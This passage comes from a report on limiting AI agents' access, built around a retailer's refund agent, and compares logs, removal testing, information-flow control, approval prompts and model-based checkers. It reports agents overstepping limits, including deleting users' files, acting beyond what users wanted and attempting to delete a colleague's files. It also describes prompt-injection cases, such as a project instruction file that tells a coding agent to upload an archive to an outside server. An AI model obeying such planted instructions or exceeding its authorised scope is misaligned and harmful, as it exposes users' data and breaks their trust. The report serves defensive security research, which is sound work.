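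Kern argues that an employee's first set of permissions is more likely to be right than the current one, because nothing has accumulated yet. The opposite is true of an agent with a development credential, because its access was broadest on the first day. But the history could still help a reviewer who would otherwise see only "read access, 40 tables" and have to guess why the refund agent has it. If the history shows that a developer requested the access in the first week, after three access errors, the reviewer has a good reason to question it.

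### Access that expires unless someone renews it

A typical access review leaves a permission in place if nobody acts, so it can miss a forgotten agent whose owner has left and that isn't on any reviewer's list. If the permission has an expiry date, the agent's access ends automatically.

No study here compares the two arrangements directly, but Baumer and colleagues made a similar comparison with three groups of 34 people. One group saw "accept" already selected for every permission, another saw "reject", and the third had to choose each time. People who started from "reject" removed 77 of the 160 permissions on average, compared with 68 for those with no preselected answer. Starting from "accept" made little difference, with an average of 66 removed.

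The extra removals weren't especially accurate. Judging by the group averages, people who started from "reject" removed about five more excessive permissions than those without a preselected answer, but also about five more needed ones. The participant who rejected everything was in this group and accounts for some of the extra needed permissions removed. Baumer and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall quality of the decisions. Expiry would therefore probably remove more access than a review, but no more accurately.

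Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong removal would do. The refund agent can work without access to staff rotas, but if its access to orders lapses on a Saturday, refunds stop until someone renews it. The retailer could keep the yearly expiry for the five tables in the role policy and let access to anything else expire after 30 days. A developer investigating a fault could then have access to an extra table for a month, and nobody would have to remember to remove that access.

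Renewing a grant automatically whenever the agent uses it would save the owner some work, but the agent would keep access to addresses and lose access to disputed payments, as it would under the log-based rule.

### Adjusting an agent's permanent access

Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege also has a slower process, which uses the record of what an agent has borrowed to adjust its permanent baseline. If the agent has borrowed the same permission in at least a fraction *θ* of its last *n* tasks, the system proposes adding it to the baseline. If the agent hasn't used a baseline permission during a review period, the system proposes removing it. The owner decides on each proposal.

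They don't recommend values for *θ* and *n*, but suggest finding them by replaying past logs. If *θ* were one half and *n* were 20, a permission would be proposed for addition to the baseline once the agent had borrowed it in 10 of its last 20 tasks. A low threshold would produce many proposals and let the baseline gradually expand, while a high one would leave the agent repeatedly borrowing a permission it always needs.

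This suits the disputed payments table much better than the cloud tools' approach does. The system would propose removing the table from the baseline after a quarter without disputes, and the owner could safely agree, because the agent could still borrow it when a dispute came up. The agent would never borrow the table often enough to regain permanent access.

The browsed tables are still a problem. If the agent could borrow access to addresses and *θ* were one fifth, the system would propose adding them permanently, because the agent opens them in about a quarter of claims. Parkinson and colleagues say that repeated use is evidence of operational need but doesn't show that permanent access is safe. For an agent that chooses its own queries, repeated use may not even be evidence of need. Parkinson and colleagues also warn that additions that each look reasonable can add up to excess access,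 so the owner has to consider the whole baseline, not just the latest proposal.

### Starting narrow and widening access

Netflix's method starts with more access than an application needs and removes some of it. *The Read-Only Ratchet* recommends starting an agent with very little access and adding more as it proves reliable. At first, the agent can only read. Next, it can propose actions, which a person approves or rejects. If people approve more than about 90% of its proposals, it can gradually start to act without approval. It advances further only after 30 days with no anomalies or attempts to go beyond its job, and returns to the previous stage if either occurs.

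The main advantage is that early mistakes do little harm. If the refund agent proposes a foolish refund, a clerk rejects it and the retailer loses no money. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also favour widening access in stages.

But the suggested tests are weak. People approve most requests from software, so a 90% approval rate may reflect the clerks' habits more than the quality of the agent's work. Thirty days without a serious incident don't prove much either, because an agent that caused two a year on average would have none in about 85% of 30-day periods.

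tianpan.co also claims that a read-only agent has a blast radius of zero, which is wrong for any agent that can put what it reads into a message. Good behaviour also isn't evidence that an agent needs to read more.

For read access, the retailer could instead start with less and add more when evidence shows the agent needs it. It could launch the agent with access to orders, returns, refund policy and payment status, and have it pass a claim to a clerk whenever the payment record shows a dispute. Each claim passed on would be a recorded case in which the agent lacked data it needed. After a year there would be about two such cases, and the retailer might well decide to let the clerk keep handling disputes.

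## Testing need by taking access away

The retailer could find out whether the refund agent needs a table by removing its access to the table and checking whether it still decides claims correctly. Testing this on real customers is slow and could stop refunds. The retailer can instead copy the agent's environment, run a claim in the copy, restore the copy to its starting state, remove access to the table and run the same claim again. Unlike a refund clerk, the agent will handle the repeated claim with no memory of the first attempt.

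The refund agent's 90-day log lists the tables it opened. A removal test measures whether the agent would have made the same decisions without them, which the log can't show.

### Why use doesn't show need

Agents make many unnecessary tool calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs in which two small models worked on research questions with tools such as web search. A judge model labelled 68.0% of the calls as removable, meaning that the agent could have skipped them or merged them with another call and still had the evidence for its answer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that cut calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by only 1.7%.

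An agent can make unnecessary calls to a tool it needs. For example, an agent that searches the web five times when two searches would do still needs the search tool. But an owner who judges need by counting calls will mistake a lot of exploration for need.

Logs may also not show a real need, because an agent can fail to use a tool it needs. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a model as needing a calculator for a problem if it failed at least once in ten attempts without one. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't use it on 39.0% of the problems, while Qwen3-8B used it without needing it on 38.2%.

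### Need as a difference in success rates

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, define how necessary a tool is for a task by experiment:

necessity = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The agent's other tools stay the same in both sets of runs, because whether the agent needs a tool depends on whether it has another way to do the same thing.

Their main example is an assistant for a software operations team. It has 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. One of its regular tasks is to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With all its tools, it succeeds 93% of the time.

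| Tool removed | Success rate without it | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud file reader | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Issue creation | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Terminal | No measurable change | About 0 |
| Email | No measurable change | About 0 |

The terminal is one of the most dangerous tools because it lets the assistant run any command on the machine. The assistant used it to search the logs in 31% of runs, often enough for a method based on how often a tool is used to keep it. Without the terminal, the assistant still finished the job by reading copies of the same logs through the file reader, though the terminal couldn't replace the file reader in the same way.

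### From single tests to roles

Testing every combination of 47 tools would take about 140 trillion sets of runs. Luo and colleagues instead limit testing to 512 runs per benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and train a model on the results. The model takes a task description and a list of available tools, and can estimate the chance of success even for combinations that nobody has tried.

To make each new run as informative as possible, the software favours combinations whose outcomes are hard for the model to predict, those that include many high-risk tools, and those that leave the agent with few tools. This made the predictions more accurate than choosing combinations at random did, even when the random method had twice as many runs.

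PRISM then groups tasks that can share a short list of tools into the same role. If there are too few roles, very different tasks have to share one, and either its list grows or some tasks fail. Having too many gives administrators more lists to review for little gain. The software stops adding roles once the benefit levels off, which gave an average of 6.7 roles.

When a new task arrives, another model reads its description and assigns a role. The assigned role was correct 94.6% of the time. If the model can't choose between two roles, the agent gets only the tools common to both, and the user has to approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

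The last step reduces the blast radius, which Luo and colleagues measure more narrowly than usual. They draw an arrow from one tool to another if the first one's output can serve as the second one's input. They then assume an attacker has planted text in one tool's output, and follow the arrows through the tools the role allows to find which high-risk tools the attacker could reach. The blast radius is the share of all high-risk tools that the attacker could reach from the worst starting point.

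Suppose the refund agent had four high-risk tools, which pay refunds, send email, change orders and close accounts. A return form contains a customer number, and all four tools accept one, so malicious text in the form could lead the agent to call any of them. The blast radius would be 100%, or 25% if the agent kept only the refund tool.

### Results on 325 tasks

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on three benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools in total. They compared it with full access and several other methods, including RoleMiner, an older technique that builds roles from records of past use.

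| Method | Tasks completed | Tools per role | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| RoleMiner | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

Like the log-based rule with the refund agent, RoleMiner removed tools that the agents rarely used but needed, and kept dangerous tools that they used often. As a result, its agents failed more tasks than PRISM's while having more than twice as many tools.

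When one or two tools were missing, PRISM correctly predicted whether a task would still succeed in 88.7% of cases. Predictions based on frequency of use were right in 66.8% of cases, and asking the agent's own language model what it needed gave 72.1%. When only 20% to 40% of the tools remained, PRISM's accuracy fell to 81.4% and the frequency method's to 55.4%. These lower figures are more relevant to the finished roles, which have 9.9 of the 45.7 tools, or 22%.

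In 486 prompt injection attacks from one of the benchmarks, agents carried out a high-risk action 58.2% of the time with full access and 6.1% with reduced access. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that required permission to change something.

The drop in completed tasks, from 79.4% to 78.2%, was small enough that it could be due to chance. If the drop were real and applied to the refund agent's 10,000 claims a year, the agent would fail to complete another 120 claims a year. The retailer might accept that in exchange for a much smaller blast radius, but it would want to know which claims were affected.

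### What the experiments leave out

One benchmark had 165 tasks, so 512 runs allowed about three per task, including one with every tool available. Agents failed about a fifth of tasks even with full access, so a single failure after a tool is removed is weak evidence that the task needed it. Most of PRISM's judgements about individual tasks therefore depend on how well the model generalises from other tasks.

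All three benchmarks are simulations, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tools return a narrower range of results than real ones. A real customer might mistype an order number, for example, and the refund agent would then need to see the customer's other orders. If every test customer typed the right number, that access would wrongly appear unnecessary.

PRISM's agents ran on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models seem better at finding alternatives when a tool fails. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced a tool's output with an error and offered a substitute. GPT-4o chose the substitute 42% of the time, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 76% to 78% of the time. PRISM's older models may therefore have needed tools that a current model could do without, so an owner should repeat the tests after changing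 the model.

PRISM also assumes that an extra tool never makes an agent less likely to succeed, but sometimes it does. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models questions they could answer unaided, then added a related tool they didn't need. The share of questions answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. GitHub cut the default tools of its coding assistant, Copilot, from 40 to 13, and success on coding benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. These results give owners a reason to remove tools even if they aren't worried about security. But Copilot could still open the other tools in groups when it needed them, so the improvement came from showing the model a shorter list rather than from reducing its access.

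PRISM's biggest gap for the refund agent is that it removes tools but doesn't restrict the data behind them. On two of the three benchmarks, it also counts a tool as high-risk only if the tool writes, sends or executes something, so a read-only tool with access to all 500,000 customers' records would add nothing to the measured blast radius.

An agent with few tools can still reach a lot of data. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes how the company cut an internal data agent from 17 tools to two. One runs database queries and the other runs any command in an isolated workspace. The agent then answered all five test questions, up from four, but it could still query the company's analytics data.

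Finally, the roles suit the mix of tasks in the tests. If the retailer started sending exchanges to the refund agent, more claims would fail or need someone's approval until the retailer ran new tests.

### Removing one permission at a time

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses removal more narrowly, to find malicious instructions given to coding agents. Many software projects include a file with instructions for agents working on the code. An attacker who can edit that file can add an instruction to upload private data.

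In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the project's instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server before finishing. Aletheia tests the request.

1. A language model turns the instructions into a list of permissions, which here are to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task with all the permissions on the list.
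3. The software restores the project, removes one permission and runs the task again with the same instructions. It repeats this for each permission.
4. The same functional tests check the code after every run. Here, they check that the function has its new name and still gives the right results.

If the code passes both with and without a permission, the task didn't need that permission. The agent can rename the function without connecting to the server, so Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. Testing *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs.

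Before accepting a result, Aletheia also checks that the removal had some effect. If the agent has permission to read one file and separate permission to read the whole folder, removing the first permission still leaves the file readable, so a successful run wouldn't show that the agent could do without the file.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of about $0.22 per file. But every test used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. A permission that an agent doesn't need for renaming a function may still be essential for publishing a new version of the software.

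Wu and colleagues took agent skills that sometimes did more than the user asked and deleted the actions that had been excessive in at least one task. Only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When they instead kept those actions but allowed them only for tasks that required them, all 249 worked.

Shi and colleagues point out two other limits. A failed run doesn't prove that the agent needed the missing permission, because it may have failed for another reason. Also, permissions that can each be removed alone may not be safe to remove together. For example, an agent with two editing programs may be able to work without either one, but still need one of them.

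*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data such as email and files, had no single smallest set of permissions. A removal test can show that each of the competing sets works, but the owner still has to compare the harm each could do and choose which one to keep.

### Testing the refund agent

The retailer already has most of what it needs for a removal test, because its test database contains only invented customers. It also needs a copy of the refund tool that records payments without making them, and a set of claims with known correct answers.

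*τ-bench* (2024), one of the benchmarks in the PRISM study, is a useful model. It includes a customer service agent for an invented shop with databases of users, products and orders, and judges success by the final state of the database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of similar airline tasks. This flaw would matter for refunds, because when a customer asks for a refund they shouldn't get, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. The retailer should therefore require the agent to record a decision and a reason, and should check both.

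The retailer can start by removing the agent's access to all 30 tables that appear in neither the log nor the role policy. If the agent still decides claims as well as before in one set of runs, the retailer doesn't need to test those tables separately. It can then remove access to the five tables the agent only browsed, such as those holding addresses and old support messages.

The retailer should remove the browsed tables first, then test each of the five tables in the role policy. Suppose the warehouse confirms each return by email, and copies end up among the old support messages. If the retailer removed only the returns table, the agent might find the same information in the messages, and the test would make the returns table look unnecessary.

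The results might look like this, with invented figures. A claim that the agent passes to a clerk counts as a failure.

| Tables removed | Ordinary claims decided correctly | Disputed claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 95% |
| The 30 unused tables and the five browsed ones | 93% | 95% |
| Those 35 and orders | 5% | 5% |
| Those 35 and disputed payments | 93% | 50% or less |

The last column exists only if someone deliberately included disputed claims in the test. With two disputes in 10,000 claims a year, a random sample of 500 past claims has about a 10% chance of containing one. If the sample contained none, the test would wrongly suggest that the agent doesn't need the disputed payments table, and the retailer would make the same mistake as with the log.

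The test needs two disputed claims, one where the bank has already returned the money and the agent should refuse the refund, and one where the customer lost the dispute and a refund may still be due. The payment record shows only that a dispute exists, so an agent without the table can't tell the two cases apart. If the test included only the first, that agent might still make the right decision by refusing out of caution.

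The retailer also has to score disputed claims separately, because PRISM keeps the average predicted success across a role's tasks above a threshold. Losing both disputed claims would lower the refund agent's yearly average by 0.02 percentage points, so PRISM would probably remove the table unless disputes had a role of their own. Even a much larger effect could go undetected, because with 100 runs for each set of tables and a success rate of about 93%, a drop of less than about seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

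Someone who knows refunds therefore still has to list the cases, much as they would when deriving the role from the job. Wu and colleagues found that systematic lists help. Their software caught 95 of 100 skills with excessive actions when it generated test requests by following each path through a skill's instructions and code, compared with 76 when it used only the skill's description. The retailer could likewise write a claim for each way a refund decision can go.

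A removal test can show that data is useful to an agent even when the agent shouldn't have it. If the retailer judged the agent against its clerks' past decisions, and the clerks had used fraud scores, the agent might do worse on the test without the scores, but the mandate would still exclude them. Wu and colleagues likewise count an unauthorised action as excessive even if the task depends on it.

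Testing could also make the owner more willing to remove access. In the earlier example, removing the 35 tables was 12.5 times as likely to cause an outage as to prevent a leak in the first year. If tests caught four out of five problems beforehand, the chance of an outage would fall from 10% to 2%, which is 2.5 times the chance of preventing a leak. The owner could also cite the test results if something still broke.

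## Leaving access broad and controlling conduct

A removal test needs a list of tasks to run. The retailer can write one because refund claims are much alike, but an office assistant's tasks are harder to list because it might prepare for a sales call in the morning and look for a missing invoice in the afternoon. Some developers therefore let an agent read whatever its user can read, but they control what it does with the data.

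Supporters of broad access mainly argue that a general assistant is useful because it can draw on everything. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes an assistant that prepares a client briefing from recent Slack messages, emails, notes of the last call and support tickets. Few users could say beforehand which of these will matter. Without the tickets, the assistant might write a briefing that looked complete but left out the client's main complaint. Microsoft gives a similar reason for the broad access of its workplace assistant, Copilot, which combines a company's documents, chats and calendars with the user's current work to make its answers relevant.

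OpenClaw is an open-source, general-purpose agent that runs on its user's computer and can execute commands there. A review in MacStories calls this access OpenClaw's most important and powerful trait, and Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that when the agent can't do something, giving it better tools often solves the problem. Okta, which sells identity software, warns that wider access gives attackers more to attack, but says that restricting an agent to one system makes it "safe but useless". Oso sells tools for narrowing agents' access, yet its *Least Privilege Manifesto* concedes that "Agents only work when they have access".

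Supporters can also argue that most harm comes from what someone does with data. A payroll clerk sees salaries, and the company suffers only if the clerk passes them on. Employers accept this risk with people, and some developers hope to accept it with agents. In an OpenAI post, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that developers should aim for agents that "can be trusted to have the same level of permissions as employees". They add that agents haven't reached this point, so for now something else has to control the agent's conduct.

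### Inheriting the user's permissions

The simplest design gives the agent its user's permissions. Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the user may view, and OpenAI does the same with ChatGPT's company search. Nobody has to write a separate policy for the agent, and when an employee changes jobs, the agent's access changes too.

But employees can usually open far more than they use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in workplace applications. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions. An agent that inherited those permissions could use the other 96% as well.

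Much of that 96% belongs to people who hardly use an application, since in most applications only four workers in 100 took any action. Workers who did take action used 17% of their permissions, so 83% is a better estimate of the unused share for an agent whose user is active.

The study counts a permission as used after a single use, so someone who opens one document out of 1,000 has used the permission to read documents. The figure for records is a better guide to how much data is exposed. Workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. Some of the rest is probably needed at other times, like the refund agent's table of disputed payments. Oso and Cyera both sell products that address the problem. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), the press release for the study, also predicts that agents will use every permission they have, but the study measured only people.

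Supporters of inheritance can reply that the fault lies in the employees' permissions, as Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues. A salary spreadsheet shared with the whole company by mistake could go unnoticed for years, until an assistant found it while answering a question about pay. Petri recommends first keeping Copilot's search out of the obvious high-risk areas, then looking for less obvious oversharing. The second step is likely to be slow, because reviewers seem to remove little access.

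The result also depends on whose permissions the agent inherits. If the refund agent inherited the permissions of the customer making the claim, it could see that customer's orders and payments but no disputes, which is narrower access than the role policy gives. If it inherited a clerk's permissions instead, it could read every customer's address.

Letting an assistant inherit its user's access also does not control where data goes. If the assistant follows an instruction hidden in an outsider's email, it acts with all of that user's access.

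### Labelling data and blocking flows

Information-flow control limits where data can go. Software labels every piece of data, copies the labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

FIDES labels data in two ways. One label records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from a mix of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other lists who may read the data, and for a combination of two items *x* and *y*:

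readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as paying money, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule alone would soon stop an assistant from doing anything useful, because a single outside email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results where the model that plans the work can't read them. The planning model gets only a name for each result and can pass that name to a tool. If the user asks for a summary of three emails, the planning model passes their names to a second model, which reads the emails and writes the summary. The second model has no tools,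 so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it send or delete anything.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies it more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model writes its whole plan as a Python program before any outside data arrives. The data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks them each time the program calls a tool.

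The refund agent would be awkward to run under these rules because every claim begins with a stranger's text, so a strict version of the first rule would block every refund. FIDES can avoid this because it also labels data with its type. A second model could read the complaint and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the customer reports damage, and the retailer's policy could accept that answer in a payment decision. Injected text might change the answer, but a customer could do the same by lying on the form. Injected text couldn't be used to name a new recipient or request somebody else's records.

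The rule about readers would keep the table of disputed payments from leaking even if the agent could read all of it. Suppose the refund team may read the table and customers may not. The agent could then send replies based on the table only to the refund team. But it couldn't tell a customer that the bank had already returned the money unless someone at the retailer had decided that customers may learn the outcome of their own disputes.

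Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injected instructions. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of them.

These systems can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes on AgentDojo by up to 30%. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is unfair, because in practice an agent without such controls has to stop and ask a person before each consequential action. When they counted those interruptions, an agent with a basic labelling system needed up to a third fewer than one without, and completed just as many tasks.

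One agent is given the rules and plans its actions to fit them, which cut interruptions by up to almost half compared with FIDES. It can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy instead of approving ten actions.

The protection doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents, because labels can get lost when one agent hands work to another. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% when the agents also passed on the labels. Agents completed fewer tasks when they passed on the labels, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

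These controls rely on someone setting the labels and policies correctly. If the retailer mistakenly labelled its address table as readable by customers, an agent with broad access could send out any of the 500,000 addresses, whereas an agent limited to the five tables in its role would have none.

### The Rule of Two

Meta has proposed a simpler control that needs no labels. Its Rule of Two lets an agent do any two of three things in one session, but not all three: take in untrusted input, use sensitive data, and send information out or make changes. For example, an agent could read strangers' messages and private records if it could not send anything out or change anything. Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege forbids much the same combination.

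The refund agent does all three on every claim, since it reads a stranger's complaint, looks up payment records and pays a refund. To follow the rule, the retailer could split each claim between two sessions. The first would read the complaint and produce only an order number and a fault code from a fixed list. The second would never see the complaint, so it could safely read the records and pay the refund.

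An office assistant's work is much harder to split up. People mostly want an assistant to read outsiders' emails, search private files and send messages, so the rule restricts exactly the agents that this approach is meant to leave free. The rule is also blunt, because it treats a session that reads one kettle order the same as one that reads the whole customer database.

Noyan's rules against combining permissions also blocked legitimate tasks, but those rules counted every permission a department held. The Rule of Two should block fewer legitimate tasks if it counts only what the agent has done in the current session.

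### Training agents to use less access

Developers can also train a model to choose the less powerful option when it has several. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 invented tasks.

Their software scores every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, which are changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting changes. For each kind, it keeps the highest score the agent reaches during the task and compares that with the amount the task requires:

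excess = max(highest score reached − score the task requires, 0)

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix. The task requires no authority to change data, so if the agent edits the program, an action with a score of 0.6, its excess is 0.6. The model earns less reward in training for excess authority, but loses nothing for authority the task requires. The software also penalises actions that the environment blocks, so the model can't learn to try everything and see what works.

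On 500 new tasks, the share the model completed without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks. Completed tasks with excess authority fell from 4.56% of all attempts to 0.79%, a large relative drop from a rate that was already fairly low.

Tu and Tu trained the model three times and reported the best version. That version scored 97.63% on a smaller test, while the other two scored about 86%, so the method doesn't reliably produce the reported result. The new tasks also ran in the same kind of environment as the training tasks. Tu and Tu recommend this training as an extra layer that doesn't replace permission checks or isolation.

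### Approval prompts and automatic checkers

The most familiar control is to ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By August 2026 the approval rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

To test how well people review such requests, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline over a session suggests that repeated prompts wear people down.

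People are better at reviewing larger requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users were evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected some simply because they disliked them.

Frequent prompts also drive people to turn them off, which Trębacz and colleagues count as a security risk in itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, resolved not to give the company's coding agent, Codex, full access to his computer. The Decoder reported that he gave in after two hours because the agent seemed to behave reasonably, and that he worries others will do the same. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who found that this happened most often when users had enabled full access and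 had neither isolation nor automatic review.

Automatic review replaces the user with a second model that approves or blocks each risky action. It is now the default mode for Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Codex has a similar feature. In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside an isolated workspace and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and a person had to step in for the other three.

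Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers did. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted while trying to help, missing about one in six, according to Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated a vague instruction from the user as permission. The checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

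Even a low rate of failed refusals matters for an agent that answers strangers all day. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. A database set to deny access to a table, by contrast, does so every time.

These checkers also focus on actions. Claude Code lets the agent read files without consulting the checker, since reading changes nothing. That fits the view that the harm lies in what an agent does with data, but the checker therefore doesn't limit how much private data enters the agent's context.

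### Telling the checker what the agent may do

A checker can often recognise a dangerous command, such as one that deletes a database, from the command alone, but an ordinary action on something that belongs to somebody else is much harder to recognise. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of actions the user had not authorised.

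In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say so. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had looked up. A careful human reviewer with the same information could have missed many of them too.

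Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request. For the old files, the statement allowed the agent to delete only those in the development area that belonged to a particular user and project. They then gave the checkers the same actions again.

| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved, before | After | Authorised actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
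| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter checker usually blocks more legitimate work, but making the scope explicit reduced both missed violations and wrongly blocked work, because the checkers no longer had to infer what was allowed. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help. In a separate comparison of several models, giving the checkers more information about the files and jobs involved didn't reduce the overall miss rate until the scope was explicit. For example, information that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't establish whether the user is allowed to delete it.

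When the researchers reran the tasks from the start with the scope statement included, none of the agents attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs, so the statement helped the agents as well as the checkers.

These results come from deliberately vague tasks, and Claude Code's figures for unauthorised actions are based on only 24 of them. The researchers also wrote the statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. A real owner would leave things out. The study doesn't test incomplete statements or attackers who try to mislead the checker.

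Even so, the missing rules explain most of the errors, and the other controls need similar rules. Tu and Tu had to define how much authority each task required before they could train a model to stay within it. FIDES needs someone to decide who may read each kind of data and which actions require trusted input. A retailer that kept the refund agent's access to all 40 tables would therefore still have to write down which claims the agent may decide, whose records it may use for each, and what it may tell the customer.

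That is most of the one-page role policy. Once the retailer has written it, the database can enforce the limits on tables and rows, and the refund tool can enforce the 200-euro cap. The checker then handles only the questions that need judgement, such as whether to give a full refund for a scratched kettle.

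## Whether needed access can be known in advance

A one-page role policy is useful only if somebody can say in advance what the agent will need. Supporters of setting access by role or by task think this is possible, while people who rely on logs or removal tests think an owner has to learn what an agent needs by watching it or by experiment. Supporters of broad access doubt that either approach works for a general assistant, because its future tasks may not resemble its past ones. The other groups tend to assume that there is one right answer to what an agent needs.

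### Whether there is a single least amount of access

Suppose the retailer rents its payment software from another company, which offers only two permissions that let an agent check whether a payment cleared. The "payments" permission also lets the agent issue refunds. The "finance read-only" permission doesn't let it change anything, but also shows it salaries and supplier invoices. Either is enough for the task, but each allows something the other doesn't. An administrator told to grant the least access must first decide whether a false refund is worse than a leak of salaries.

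*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* measured how often a task has no single least grant of permissions, using the permission lists that Microsoft and Google publish. It defines a permission by the set of operations it allows. A grant of one or more permissions is sufficient if it covers every operation in the task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only some of the operations it allows. If a task has two minimal grants that allow different sets of operations, it has no single least grant.

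On Microsoft Graph, this was true of 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks, depending on whether the program acted for a work account, for a personal account or on its own. The highest figure comes from only 24 tasks. On Google the share was 3.2%, probably because Google divides its permissions more finely. The tasks came from how each company groups its operations, not from records of agents at work, so real agents could run into the problem more or less often.

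Google's list includes a pair of permissions, much like the retailer's, that let a program read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service.

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first permission reaches less, but the second can change less. The study compared competing grants by the three measures in the table and by whether each grant reached any administrative functions. For 28.7% of the competing pairs on Google, two of the four measures ranked the grants in opposite order.

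A program that needs to list and create permission grants on Microsoft Graph can use either a permission that covers 11 operations or one that covers 355. Each allows something the other doesn't. Microsoft rates both at level 4 on its four-level privilege scale, so the scale wouldn't help an administrator choose between them.

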